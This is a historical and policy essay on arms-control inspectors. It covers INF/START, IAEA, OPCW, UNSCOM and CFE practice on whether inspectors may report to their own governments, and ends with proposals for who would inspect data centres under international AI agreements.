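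Because the same image served both purposes, the Soviet government's fear was reasonable even if every American at Votkinsk was honest. The American demand for scans was also reasonable, since the treaty allowed them and measuring the canister could not replace them. Any solution had to limit what the machine recorded or who could keep the result. Two of the Soviet objections, to tape storage and to operating procedures, concerned these matters.

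Opening the canister on 9 March had settled the treaty question while revealing less about the missile, since a person with a flashlight saw only the outside. But the monitors could insist on an opening only eight times a year, so Washington was never likely to accept it as a permanent substitute.

### Resident monitors under START

The argument about how close monitors should get to Soviet production continued in the START talks. Washington demanded monitors at rocket motor plants, and Moscow suggested final assembly plants instead before Washington dropped the demand. In November 1990 Baker wrote to Shevardnadze to propose a compromise, which appears in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1990). The United States would accept monitoring at final assembly plants for single-warhead mobile missiles, such as the SS-25, but still wanted monitors at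 the motor plants for missiles with several warheads.

Baker acknowledged that Shevardnadze was concerned about the effect of such monitoring on Soviet programmes. He offered to keep the post at Magna open for the time being and to drop an American plan to put unique tags on missiles. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk, where START extended their mission beyond the INF Treaty's 13 years.

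## Reporting findings home and using them as intelligence

An American team left a Soviet missile base with a signed inspection report, sometimes a few instant photographs, and its members' notes. The Soviet escorts had copies of the report and any photographs, but not of the notes.

The report was a narrow document that contained the signed measurements and, under the INF inspection protocol reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, any question the escorts could not settle, along with the escorts' explanation. The reports from the summer of 1988 had lasting value because they became part of the baseline data for the rest of the treaty's duration, as Harahan explains.

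### From the base to Washington

After inspecting Rechitsa in July 1988, Kelley's team flew through Moscow to Frankfurt and stayed there to prepare for another inspection a few days later. Lajoie, who had gone with the team, continued to Washington for briefings and press conferences, according to FAS.

Frankfurt was one of two "gateways" that OSIA set up for its teams. The other, at Yokota Air Base near Tokyo, served teams entering the eastern Soviet Union through Ulan-Ude. FAS reports that eight teams flew to Frankfurt and four to Yokota in late June 1988. Harahan describes the gateways as assembly points where inspectors formed their teams, collected their equipment and received final instructions.

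The gateways also handled teams on their way to inspections. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave about a year after inspections began, Lajoie said that OSIA had set up a "briefing/debriefing apparatus" at both places, along with a small staff for operations and supplies. He explained that the agency averaged two inspections a day in July and August 1988 and would have risked missing the treaty's deadlines if every team had started from the United States.

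The gateways probably had a security advantage too, since Frankfurt or Yokota would have been the first place where most teams could discuss a visit freely. Inspectors at a Soviet base could telephone their embassy only over Soviet lines, and the embassy was not a safe place to talk either. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989) refers to Soviet bugging of the embassy's typewriters and to listening devices in its unfinished new building.

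Lajoie does not identify the people who questioned the returning teams, so they may have been OSIA staff, intelligence officers or both. Intelligence agencies may not have needed to send anyone to the gateways, because Lajoie said the teams themselves included technical specialists and analysts from "various government agencies", whose knowledge helped the inspectors recognise what they were looking at. His example of a typical member was a specialist who had studied the SS-20 for a dozen years.

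Lajoie's remark is good evidence that intelligence analysts went on inspections. He did not name their employers, but few Americans outside the intelligence agencies and their contractors had reason to spend a dozen years on one Soviet missile. The Defense Intelligence Agency's podcast *DIA Connections* (2022) adds a little support. The notice for its episode on the INF Treaty calls the treaty an example of the agency "supporting treaty compliance by extensive on-site inspections". The notice is publicity written more than thirty years later, and the support could have meant anything from training to sending people.

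The findings went from the gateways to Washington. According to *Arms Control*, a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, many federal departments and agencies there shared responsibility for deciding whether the Soviet Union was complying.

In December 1987 Colin Powell, then the national security adviser, told the task force designing the new inspection agency that the government would judge compliance with the INF Treaty as it did for every other treaty. That system already relied on intelligence agencies, so inspectors' findings became one more source for their analysts, as the Reagan administration had planned.

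### Whose information it was

Section VI, paragraph 2 of the INF inspection protocol barred inspectors, even after they left the role, from disclosing what they learned during inspections "except with the express permission of the inspecting Party". The inspecting Party was the country that sent them, so American inspectors needed permission from Washington and Soviet inspectors from Moscow.

If an American inspector walking to a missile shelter notices that half the trucks at the base have flat tyres, the United States can let him tell the CIA, a NATO ally or a newspaper. The Soviet Union has no veto, even though the trucks and the base are Soviet. If he tells the newspaper without US permission, he breaks the treaty, because it gives his own government control over the information.

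The clause in effect treated what an inspector learned as the property of his government. It bound the inspector but did not limit his government's use of his findings. It also did not distinguish facts about banned missiles from anything else he noticed.

The same rule applied in the allied countries where the two sides kept missiles. A Soviet officer inspecting Greenham Common needed Moscow's permission, not Britain's, to talk about the inspection.

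A host had reasons to accept this. It could not have stopped inspectors from reporting to their own government, and an inspection would have been pointless without those reports. The clause at least protected the host from an inspector who wanted to sell his story or make accusations to the press. It also let the inspecting government consider a suspicious finding before anyone announced it.

Colonel Paul Nelson followed the rule in July 1988, when a reporter from the Soviet news agency TASS asked him about his team's inspection of a launcher plant in Sverdlovsk. In the interview, which FAS quotes, Nelson said he was satisfied with Soviet cooperation but had no right under the treaty to comment on the results. His Soviet hosts already had the results in the signed report.

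The INF clause was stricter than the one in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe because it covered private conversations as well as public disclosure. The 1990 treaty's rule covers only public disclosure, according to *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), part of the British law that put that treaty's inspections into effect.

START probably kept the INF disclosure rule, since it took over much of the earlier protocol, and New START may have done the same. Removing the rule would not have given the host control over the findings, because START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* also protected inspectors' papers. Without the rule, inspectors would simply have been subject to their own country's secrecy laws.

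### What American intelligence gained

The CIA's Arms Control Intelligence Staff coordinated briefings on the INF Treaty for the Senate intelligence committee in 1987 and 1988, bringing in the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau. A later deputy director of the staff has said publicly that her duties included monitoring the treaty and supplying the intelligence that gave Washington confidence in Russian compliance (Gruner 2014, *Back to the Future with INF (and SRINF)*).

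Gruner counts the inspections, which ended in May 2001, among the main tools that analysts had. Writing after the State Department had accused Russia of violating the treaty, she regretted that her successors would have to work without inspections. Her account is direct testimony from a CIA official that inspections served intelligence analysts. She may overrate what inspections could have done in 2014, because the accusation reportedly concerned test flights of a new cruise missile and inspectors had been limited to sites on the treaty's list.

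American officers told the Los Angeles Times that the data the Soviet Union handed over in 1988, before anyone visited a base, was fuller than what the United States had collected through intelligence. Inspections then let analysts check both. For example, they could compare an estimate of a base's launchers made from satellite pictures with a count made on the ground, which might also help them read pictures of other bases more accurately.

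Inspections also produced technical information that satellites could not. Lajoie recalled that Soviet officials at first said an SS-20 was too unstable to leave its climate-controlled canister. They later took one out and separated its two stages, and American inspectors measured and weighed them. A missile's size and weight are among the first things an analyst would want to know to estimate its range and payload.

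Lajoie also said openly that Americans at Votkinsk were "poking around" a long-range Soviet missile to verify a treaty on shorter-range ones.

START gave inspections a larger role in intelligence work because it limited warheads, which American intelligence could not reliably count by itself. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 1992 report on the treaty gives an example. In September 1990 the Soviet Union declared that its deployed SS-N-18 submarine missiles all carried three warheads each. The Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA and oversaw the other intelligence agencies, acknowledged that U.S. intelligence could not determine whether this was true.

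START allowed each side ten inspections a year to count the warheads on missiles. The committee expected these to help American intelligence judge "over time" whether Russia was putting extra warheads on its missiles, at least those in silos. A hypothetical example shows why this would take time. If inspectors checked one randomly chosen missile per visit, and one missile in ten carried too many warheads, ten visits would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, and thirty visits about a 96 per cent chance. If only one missile in a hundred were overloaded, a year of inspections would have about a 10 per cent chance. The inspections were therefore much better at exposing large-scale cheating, which would also have mattered more militarily.

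The committee regarded the inspections as part of intelligence work. It said the United States would monitor START through "cooperative measures" as well as satellite images, intercepted signals, human sources and published information. An adviser to the Director of Central Intelligence told the committee what kinds of analysis the agencies would write for the officials who had to judge compliance.

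The inspections left serious gaps. The Director said that the agencies could "neither confirm nor refute" Soviet figures for missiles in storage, and that some undeclared missiles might be at unknown sites. He did not think the Soviets had run a large programme to hide several hundred or more. Recounting missiles at a declared base could not reduce this uncertainty much. Lajoie said that satellites and other national technical means were "by far the more crucial" tool, because inspectors could visit only the listed sites.

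For the same reason, inspections did not immediately reduce the need for other intelligence. During the INF debate, the Senate committee got the administration to commit to paying for more technical collection to monitor that treaty and future ones. The committee's 1992 report, however, suggested that START's verification rules might allow some cuts in intelligence systems if the other side obeyed them.

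Far less is public about what the Soviet government did with its inspectors' findings. Someone very likely shared them with the GRU, but there is no Soviet counterpart to Gruner's account or the Senate reports.

### Evidence that both sides expected it

The text of the INF Treaty is the best evidence because both governments agreed to it. They wrote the disclosure clause on the assumption that inspectors would come home with information that their governments might want to keep private, and the rules on equipment and escorts on the assumption that visitors might try to learn things unrelated to the treaty. But these rules are better evidence that the two governments expected such attempts than that they tolerated them, since a government can guard against something without accepting it.

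Official testimony is further evidence that inspectors were expected to gather intelligence, though it mostly reflects American expectations. In 1988, counterintelligence experts told the Senate committee about the intelligence threat from Soviet inspectors in the United States and to American inspectors in the Soviet Union. The committee covered the subject in a classified 350-page report, but its public summary omits how serious the experts thought the threat was. Because the experts' job was to look for spies, their testimony is better evidence of American assumptions than of what the Soviet inspectors did.

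Lajoie gave the clearest statement on tolerance in an autumn 1988 interview, which appears in the Los Angeles Times' *‘A Changing Relationship’*. He said the Soviet bases had been "pretty much vacuumed" before his teams arrived. Normal traffic, training and maintenance had stopped, and the hosts had covered serial numbers and instructions on the walls. American bases did the same. He said each side made sure the other got no "freebies".

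Lajoie had seen both sides of the arrangement and spoke about it without complaint. In his account, each host assumed that visitors would look at whatever was in view, and the host was responsible for hiding what it wanted to protect. His account is more consistent with accepted collection than the treaty text alone is. It also suggests that inspectors gained only modest extra information, since they could learn little about a base's routine when its normal work had stopped.

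Soviet officers were less direct. One told an American at an SS-20 base that a year earlier he would have been arrested and "quite probably shot for treason" for showing him all this. He clearly understood the value of what he was showing, though the remark reached the newspaper through someone else. FAS quotes Colonel Shabalin, General Medvedev's deputy, as saying that the INF inspections had proved their effectiveness and could serve as a model for strategic weapons. He probably would not have recommended more inspections if he had thought the Americans were abusing the first ones. But he was speaking in public, and neither he nor Medvedev discussed intelligence gathering in their quoted remarks.

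PSR's declassified study of inspections included a section on "Collateral Intelligence Concerns" at American Pershing bases, so the people planning inspections had considered what Soviet visitors might learn incidentally. This is weaker evidence than Lajoie's interview because it concerns only planning, and only on the American side.

Memoirs are individually the weakest evidence, because they were written long afterward by people with stories to tell. One example is Justin Lifflander's claim that the KGB assumed every American at Votkinsk was a spy. But his memories as a guest agree with what American hosts believed about their own visitors. The assumption also outlived the Cold War. *Maintaining post-Cold War treaty on Ramstein*, published in the Kaiserslautern American long after INF inspections ended, quotes an American named Taylor on how Ramstein Air Base in Germany prepared for inspections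 under a later treaty. He predicted that the visitors would be "trying to gain some intelligence".

There is less evidence about what American inspectors were ordered to do when they noticed something outside the treaty's subject. They had to keep to the weapons the treaty covered, but that rule governed where they looked and what they measured, so it doesn't settle whether they should have recorded other things they happened to see. The officers planning the agency arranged training with the Defense Intelligence College, part of the Defense Intelligence Agency, so some inspectors may have heard advice on this from intelligence instructors.

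The most specific instruction appears in Ritter's Truthdig essay, where he recalls Colonel Englund telling him before his first trip to Votkinsk to keep "your eyes open, your mouth shut and your brain on". Englund wanted him to learn how monitoring worked, so this was not an order to collect intelligence. Still, it fairly describes what any former attaché would have done at a missile base without being ordered to.

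### Where observation became espionage

In its 1992 report, the Senate committee warned against using inspections as a "cover for illegal intelligence activity" but welcomed the information American intelligence would gain from them about Russian missiles. The committee must therefore have been concerned about what inspectors might do beyond their permitted work, rather than about information gathering itself.

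The INF rules make it possible to say fairly exactly where the line was:

| What an inspector might do | How the INF rules treated it |
|---|---|
| Count and measure declared missiles | A right |
| Notice other things on the escorted route and write them down | Not forbidden, but the host could cover them up |
| Describe them to intelligence analysts at home | Allowed, if his own government agreed |
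| Describe them to a newspaper | A breach, unless his own government agreed |
| Use a leisure trip from Votkinsk to study another factory | A breach, because such trips were for leisure only |
| Slip away from his escorts | A breach, because they controlled his movements |
| Bring in a hidden sensor | A breach, and espionage |
| Recruit an official to hand over secrets | A breach of the duty to obey local law, and espionage |

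An inspector who walked away from his escort might just have been lost or bored, but he would have removed the host's main protection and given it good reason to suspect him of spying. Recruiting agents and planting devices were different in kind from looking around, because they were meant to obtain what the host had decided to hide and could go on producing information after the inspector had gone home.

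The line between tolerated observation and espionage was clearer for an inspector than for an attaché. As an attaché in Moscow, Lajoie had tried to see SS-20s by taking a telephoto lens to parades, staying out late for the rehearsals and travelling by train toward suspected missile areas. The Los Angeles Times describes some of this as skirting a narrow line. Lajoie and the Soviet authorities might easily have disagreed about whether a particular train journey crossed it. On an inspection, the host chose the route and escorts came along, so an inspector would usually have known when he was breaking the rules.

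The two sides still disputed what the rules allowed. Ritter writes that during the 1990 quarrel over X-raying missiles at Votkinsk, the Soviet side protested that the Americans were intruding illegally in the plant's operations. This is the most serious known Soviet complaint about the inspectors' conduct. It concerned delays and an X-ray machine that the treaty permitted, and Ritter does not report any accusation of espionage.

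There seems to be no publicly reported case in which either country expelled an INF or START inspector for spying. The Senate committee's 1989 report summarises espionage cases from the previous two years, involving at least 17 Americans, and none of the summaries mentions an inspector or escort. But inspections had run for only six months of that period, and spies often work for years before anyone catches them.

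The lack of known expulsions is also limited evidence, because a host could have an inspector removed without announcing it. Both sides had reason to avoid a scandal, since an expulsion could have led to retaliation against their own inspectors. Minor cases could easily have stayed secret. A long series of serious cases is less likely, because both countries continued INF inspections for the full 13 years and accepted more under START.

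## Keeping national intelligence out of multilateral inspectorates

The American and Soviet governments both expected American officers who inspected Soviet missile bases to tell intelligence analysts what they had seen. An inspector for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, would break one of the agency's basic staff rules by doing the same. The IAEA is an international inspectorate, meaning that its inspectors answer to an international organisation rather than to their own governments.

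Lieutenant Colonel Tom Brock led an INF inspection team, and in the spring of 1990 he helped the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) plan its staffing for a new treaty on conventional forces in Europe. He served the American government in both jobs. In 1991 he joined the United Nations commission that was disarming Iraq, where he was supposed to serve the UN although he was still an American Army officer.

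### The duties of international staff

Article VII of the IAEA Statute forbids the agency's staff, including its guards, to "seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency". They also may not disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work. Member countries promise in the same paragraph not to try to influence them. The Director General swears not to accept instructions from any government in an oath published as the IAEA's *Oath of Office*.

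The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has almost the same rule. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, its inspectors may not take instructions "from any Government or from any other source external to the Organization". They are responsible only to the Conference and the Executive Council, where the member governments vote.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* bars staff from passing on what they learn about a member country to "any State, organization or person outside the Technical Secretariat", the part of the OPCW that employs them. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The Director-General must punish anyone who breaks the rules and, in serious cases, can waive an inspector's immunity so that a court can try them.

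The annex also bars OPCW inspectors from recording incidental information unrelated to checking compliance with the treaty, and from reporting it to their own governments. This rules out the kind of collection accepted in INF inspections, even when inspectors have only looked at what was in front of them.

The OPCW can release information about a country if that country consents, whereas under the INF Treaty that decision belonged to the inspecting government. IAEA practice is similar to the OPCW's. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) quotes the agency's model agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, which bars it from communicating what it learns to "any State, organization or person". The agreement also lets a country reject a proposed inspector.

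These rules forbid any government to direct an inspector privately, but they allow governments to direct an inspectorate together and in the open. Governments elect the boards that supervise the Director General, and OPCW members routinely receive each other's declarations, along with general reports on inspections. In an interview by Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, former IAEA official Tariq Rauf said that member states fund the agency and instruct its Director General through its governing bodies. He added that the Director General and the staff must nonetheless be impartial and appear so.

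Neither article excludes people who have worked in intelligence. Both call for staff with efficiency, competence and integrity, drawn from as many countries as possible. A former military attaché could apply, provided he no longer worked for his old employer.

### The UN commission in Iraq

These principles faced their hardest test in the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). The Security Council created it in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, remove documents, interview people and fly its own reconnaissance. Iraq at first rejected these terms as an infringement of its sovereignty, but accepted them on 14 May 1991 under heavy pressure, including an implicit threat of renewed military action.

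UNSCOM had to find experienced inspectors quickly, as OSIA had in 1988, and borrowed many of them from governments. According to Scott Ritter's Truthdig essay, UNSCOM's first director of operations was Colonel Douglas Englund, the former commander at Votkinsk, and Brock was Englund's principal operations officer. They copied the INF method of sending separate teams to check what the host had declared. Englund brought in Ritter, who had just left the Marines, to set up an intelligence unit so that UNSCOM could assess information for itself.

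The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments, but Englund and Brock were on loan rather than on staff. Ritter writes that American intelligence officials regarded both men as serving officers who ultimately answered to Washington. In December 1991 the CIA proposed a huge search for a hidden Iraqi missile force, by teams that included many American special operations troops. Englund and Brock opposed the plan, but Washington told them it would go ahead anyway. Englund took control of the search, put a Norwegian colonel in command and had Ritter supply intelligence independently of the CIA. The search found no missiles.

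Ritter says that OSIA recalled Brock at the end of that month and that Brock was forced to retire. Before Englund left UNSCOM in 1993, he pressed the UN to hire Ritter as a permanent employee, which would put him beyond that kind of pressure. Ritter is the only source for these quarrels, but any government that lends an officer to an inspectorate can recall him, and the officer knows that it will decide his next posting.

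Iraq also hid weapons, which made UNSCOM depend more on governments. TIME described a "slow slide into espionage" by inspectors who could not do their job by monitoring alone. Among other methods, they intercepted Iraqi communications. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman until 1997, said that the UN had run and controlled this eavesdropping, according to a news report reproduced by Global Policy Forum. Ritter agreed, but said that the United States took it over in April 1998 with the approval of Ekéus's successor, Richard Butler. Ritter said that by July Americans could listen in remotely.

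CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* summarises a March 1999 Washington Post report that the American technicians who installed and maintained UNSCOM's remote cameras were intelligence operatives, and that they hid antennas in the equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. The Post said that the spying lasted three years and that UNSCOM did not know of it, authorise it or benefit from it. A White House spokesman, David Leavy, replied that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM defeat Iraqi concealment. He would not comment on whether Washington had kept the operation secret from UNSCOM.

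According to a New York Times report cited by CBS News, Ritter claimed in the proofs of his 1999 book that he had organised some of the most intricate inspections with a senior CIA official, and that CIA paramilitary operatives had served on the teams. His later essay, in which he describes protecting UNSCOM from the agency, leaves out this cooperation.

Hiding antennas in another organisation's cameras would have been espionage under the INF Treaty too, so the worst of these allegations is little help in distinguishing the two systems. According to CBS News, American officials had always acknowledged that working with UNSCOM gave them valuable information about Iraq as a by-product. This is a better comparison, because such a by-product was normal between Washington and Moscow but part of a scandal at UNSCOM. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, said he would have preferred everyone "on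 the U.N.'s ticket" to concentrate on disarmament.

### Reciprocity, authority and ownership

Under the INF Treaty, each government could learn something in return for what it revealed, whereas Iraq could inspect no one. Ritter makes a version of this argument in Truthdig, contrasting a treaty that bound both sides with a disarmament order imposed on one side under threat of force.

Iraq also had more to fear from what inspectors learned. The United States bombed Iraq several times during the 1990s, and Ritter believes that it valued the inspections mainly as a way to weaken Saddam Hussein's government. A description of a guard post outside a presidential building could have helped an attacker. Leavy and a participant in the eavesdropping both evidently understood why Iraq would worry about this. The news report on the eavesdropping quotes the participant as saying that his team would "dump"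 anything it heard about Saddam's personal safety, and Leavy insisted that Washington had not used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to try to change the regime.

The lack of reciprocity therefore explains much of the anger in Baghdad, but it does not explain why the OPCW bars inspectors from reporting to their own governments. All OPCW members, including the United States and Russia, must admit its inspectors. If this equal duty were enough to make national reporting acceptable, the OPCW could allow it.

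A better, more careful version of the argument is that members would gain very unequal amounts of intelligence if inspectors reported to their governments. In an organisation with members all over the world, only some countries have a citizen on any particular team. Countries with many experts on the staff would learn a great deal about the others, while a small country might learn nothing and still have the same duty to open its factories.

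Commercial secrets would make this worse, because the OPCW inspects private chemical plants whose competitors may be based in the inspector's own country. Greco reports that the chemical industry supported the convention during negotiations but insisted on protection for business information. He thought the convention might carry a higher risk of losing confidential information than any previous arms control agreement.

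A more direct reason for calling national collection a breach is the source of the inspector's authority. Kelley's team entered the base at Rechitsa because the Soviet Union had promised the United States that American officers could inspect it. The United States had no such right in Iraq. An American could enter an Iraqi ministry with an UNSCOM team only because the Security Council had ordered Iraq to admit the commission for the purpose of disarmament. If he used the visit to collect information for a separate American purpose, he was using access that Iraq did not owe his country, even if the information did Iraq no harm.

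If the findings belong to the organisation, a practical test of whether an inspector has gone too far is whether the organisation agreed to share them. Ekéus's eavesdropping was extremely intrusive, but on his account the UN controlled it and used it for its own task. The hidden antennas described by the Washington Post clearly fail the test, because UNSCOM did not know about them. The 1998 arrangement is harder to judge. Butler had reportedly approved it, but as chairman he could not extend the purposes for which the Security Council had sent inspectors to Iraq, and the commission could not easily check what Americans at a remote listening post did with the recordings.

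Ownership of the findings cannot be the whole explanation, however, because treaty drafters choose the owner. They could have given OPCW inspectors' findings to the inspectors' governments. A treaty with many parties and no international inspectors can help show whether the number of countries involved left the drafters no choice.

### National inspectors in a treaty with many parties

The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The signatories gave every country the right to inspect and the duty to accept inspections, rather than setting up an inspectorate. The treaty's text appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and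 Regimes*.

The CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* (1990) placed inspection teams "under the control and responsibility of the inspecting State Party". A team could have up to nine members, including inspectors from other countries. The protocol did not forbid inspectors to report to their governments. Findings could be made public only with the consent of the country that had led the inspection. That country and the host each kept a copy of the report, and either could forward it to other treaty members.

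In some ways the protocol gave a trained observer more freedom to observe than the INF Treaty had. INF inspectors had to ask their escorts to take a Polaroid, whereas CFE inspectors could use their own video and still cameras, binoculars, dictaphones and laptop computers. At large sites they could also ask for a helicopter flight of up to an hour, although the host could keep them away from places it had designated as sensitive.

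Hosts also had a stronger veto over people, perhaps in return. A country could strike any name from another country's list at any time, without giving a reason, and the other country could not refuse. START let hosts do this only with proposed monitors and aircrew. The difference may reflect the number of people involved. Each country could list 400 inspectors, so a host could have to consider up to 8,400 names from the other 21 signatories.

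Under the protocol, no country had to accept more than half of its yearly inspection quota from any one other country, so the United States could not have carried out every inspection of Soviet forces by itself. An ally with a small intelligence service could send its own officers to a Soviet tank regiment or put one on a partner's team.

The US government used its existing agency, OSIA, for the American part of this work. OSIA's European staff grew from 20 in May 1990 to more than 127 in July 1992. Lawrence Kelley, who had led the first team to Rechitsa, became its chief of operations and decided that every CFE team should be able to both inspect and escort. Although more countries had joined in, the former attachés and INF team chiefs did not have to change their loyalties.

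| | INF | CFE | OPCW | UNSCOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries taking part | Two at first | 22 at signing | Nearly all | One inspected, on behalf of the UN |
| Who had the right to inspect | Each government | Each government | The organisation | The commission |
| Could the inspected country send its own inspectors in return? | Yes | Yes | No, but every member accepts inspections | No |
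| Who controlled the findings | The inspecting government | Mainly the inspecting government | The organisation, with a say for the host | The commission, under the Security Council |

National collection was accepted under the CFE Treaty, which had many parties, so the number of parties does not explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids inspectors to report home. Reciprocity does not explain it either, because countries accept inspections on equal terms under both agreements. The important difference is that a CFE inspector used his own government's right to enter a base, while an OPCW inspector uses the organisation's.

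In all four cases, whoever holds the right to inspect also controls the findings, so the cases cannot show which of the two matters more. The right to inspect probably comes first. Governments that let an organisation enter their territory want assurance that no other government will exploit that access, and they get that assurance by making the findings the organisation's property. Reciprocity then affects how willingly a host tolerates the inspectors, whichever system it has joined.

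Under the CFE Treaty, the Joint Consultative Group, where all the parties met, was to work out measures to ensure that inspection findings were used "solely for the purposes of this Treaty". An officer who passed on gossip about a regiment's morale would hardly have met that standard. In December 1988 the UN General Assembly had endorsed a similar principle for arms control in general, as Greco notes. But the CFE clause provided for future measures and imposed no ban of its own, and the group could act only if no member objected. Accepted information gathering was therefore still possible under the CFE Treaty, though on paper the parties were less comfortable with it than the two INF governments had been.

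Equal rights did not guarantee lasting goodwill either. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022), Russia came to see the inspections as too intrusive and tried to foil Western teams when it could, until it withdrew from the treaty, ending the inspections.

### What separation costs

International inspectorates still need help from national intelligence services because they have no spy satellites or agents, and a cheating country will not list its secret sites in a declaration. Article VIII of the IAEA Statute says that members should give the agency any information they judge helpful. The ban on taking instructions from a government does not stop an inspectorate from using information that the government provides.

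UNSCOM accomplished a great deal with such help. A panel of experts under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim reviewed its work for the Security Council in early 1999. *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 longer-range missiles Iraq had imported, and had supervised or confirmed the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. The panel concluded that UN inspectors had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons programmes.

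The panel still wanted to change the relationship with governments. It recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. It also said that dealings with intelligence providers "should be one-way only", as quoted by the Acronym Institute. The Security Council largely followed this advice in December 1999, when it replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC recruited its own inspectors, and governments could give it intelligence but could expect none back.

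A one-way rule gives intelligence services less reason to help. A service that passes on a tip about a suspicious warehouse would like to know what the inspectors found there, partly to learn whether its source is reliable. Tips can be wrong, as in the failed missile search of December 1991. Without feedback, the service cannot easily correct a bad source, and its next tip may be no better. An inspectorate's published reports would often reveal the findings in general terms, which would reduce the problem.

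The preference for UN employees can also exclude expertise, because governments employ many of the people who know most about weapons. According to a report that de Messieres prepared for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, Security Council members who wanted to placate Iraq pressed Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, to keep experienced arms control professionals out of the new commission. A rule on independence may be meant only to exclude spies, but a government that fears capable inspectors can use it against them. The report nevertheless argues that a purely national approach could not succeed, even for the United States.

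Strict confidentiality can also make an inspectorate less useful to the countries that rely on it. Greco found few cases of alleged misconduct by IAEA staff, none of them very significant. In November 1991, he wrote that the greater concern was whether the agency could give early warning that a country was seeking nuclear weapons, and he saw a danger in exaggerating the need for secrecy. He had good reason to say so, since inspectors were then uncovering an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that the IAEA's routine inspections had missed.

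The IAEA's later record in Iraq suggests that an inspectorate can be effective without answering to a national government. By 1999, according to Amorim, it had a "technically coherent picture" of the nuclear programme and only a few remaining questions, while UNSCOM still had important gaps, especially on biological weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear programme needs large plants and rare materials, while simple equipment with ordinary civilian uses can produce biological agents. The IAEA also worked closely with UNSCOM and received intelligence from governments, so its record does not show that it could have managed without national help.

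Critics of UNSCOM also claimed that American spying had destroyed it. Vest and Madsen (1999), in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, blamed American eavesdropping, and Ritter writes that the CIA's influence caused Iraq to lose faith in the process. The inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, before most of the revelations about spying, so the publicity cannot have driven them out. Iraq may well have suspected spying long before then, but it also had weapons and documents to hide from any inspector, however impartial.

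According to Truthdig, Englund believed that Iraq hid weapons partly because it did not trust the inspectors, and that it might cooperate with a commission free of American control. Ritter counts Iraq's admission in March 1992 that it had kept nearly 100 ballistic missiles as a success for Englund's approach. But Iraq concealed the full extent of its biological weapons programme until 1995.

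## Choosing between national and international inspectors for AI agreements

International limits on advanced AI would require inspectors to check data centres, the buildings where companies keep the thousands of specialised chips that train and run large AI models. These inspectors could be officers of a rival government, as under the INF Treaty, or staff of an international organisation, as at the OPCW. Most proposals cover what inspectors would check in much more detail than whom they would work for.

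### Early proposals

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) described both national and international inspectors but did not choose between them. Baker was more concerned with secrecy, and thought the nuclear record was encouraging. Governments had feared that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but an IAEA report found no substantiated leak of inspection data. Some governments with nuclear weapons also opened their own civilian plants to the agency, which eased other countries' fear of a commercial disadvantage. Under New START, the host country put a soft cover over a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

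In 2023, nobody had a method ready for checking chips without exposing the data on them. Baker concluded that if engineers found one, secrecy about AI would be no harder to manage than secrecy about missiles.

A year later, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) listed what inspectors might do at a data centre. They could compare the chips' serial numbers with a declared inventory, look for tampering, add up the site's computing power and examine records of large training runs, the process that produces AI models. At an AI company, they could also review code and interview staff.

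Wasil and colleagues wrote that "national or international inspectors" could make these visits but did not discuss the choice further. To protect trade secrets, they suggested giving inspectors enough access to rule out a banned training run but not enough to see exactly what the chips were doing. This aim is sensible but hard to achieve, because the records that would reveal a banned run may also reveal a company's methods.

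Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, preferred the international model. He proposed an International AI Agency that would set safeguards and monitor compliance with them. The agency would also harmonise national regulation, under which auditors could send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer might indicate an undeclared training run, without revealing the content of the chip's work to the auditor. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips, so even a country with no AI industry would have a reason to admit inspectors.

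### Checking by machine

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also leaves open who would inspect, since its "Verifier" could be a government body or a third party. It proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

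Their main protection against spying is to have machines do the most sensitive checks. A company would declare which models it had trained and how. Trusted computers would then rerun randomly chosen pieces of the training to see whether they produced the claimed results. Only a short answer, such as pass or fail, would leave the room. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, while the host would guard the exits and control what information left. This resembles the INF storeroom at the airport, which neither side could open alone.

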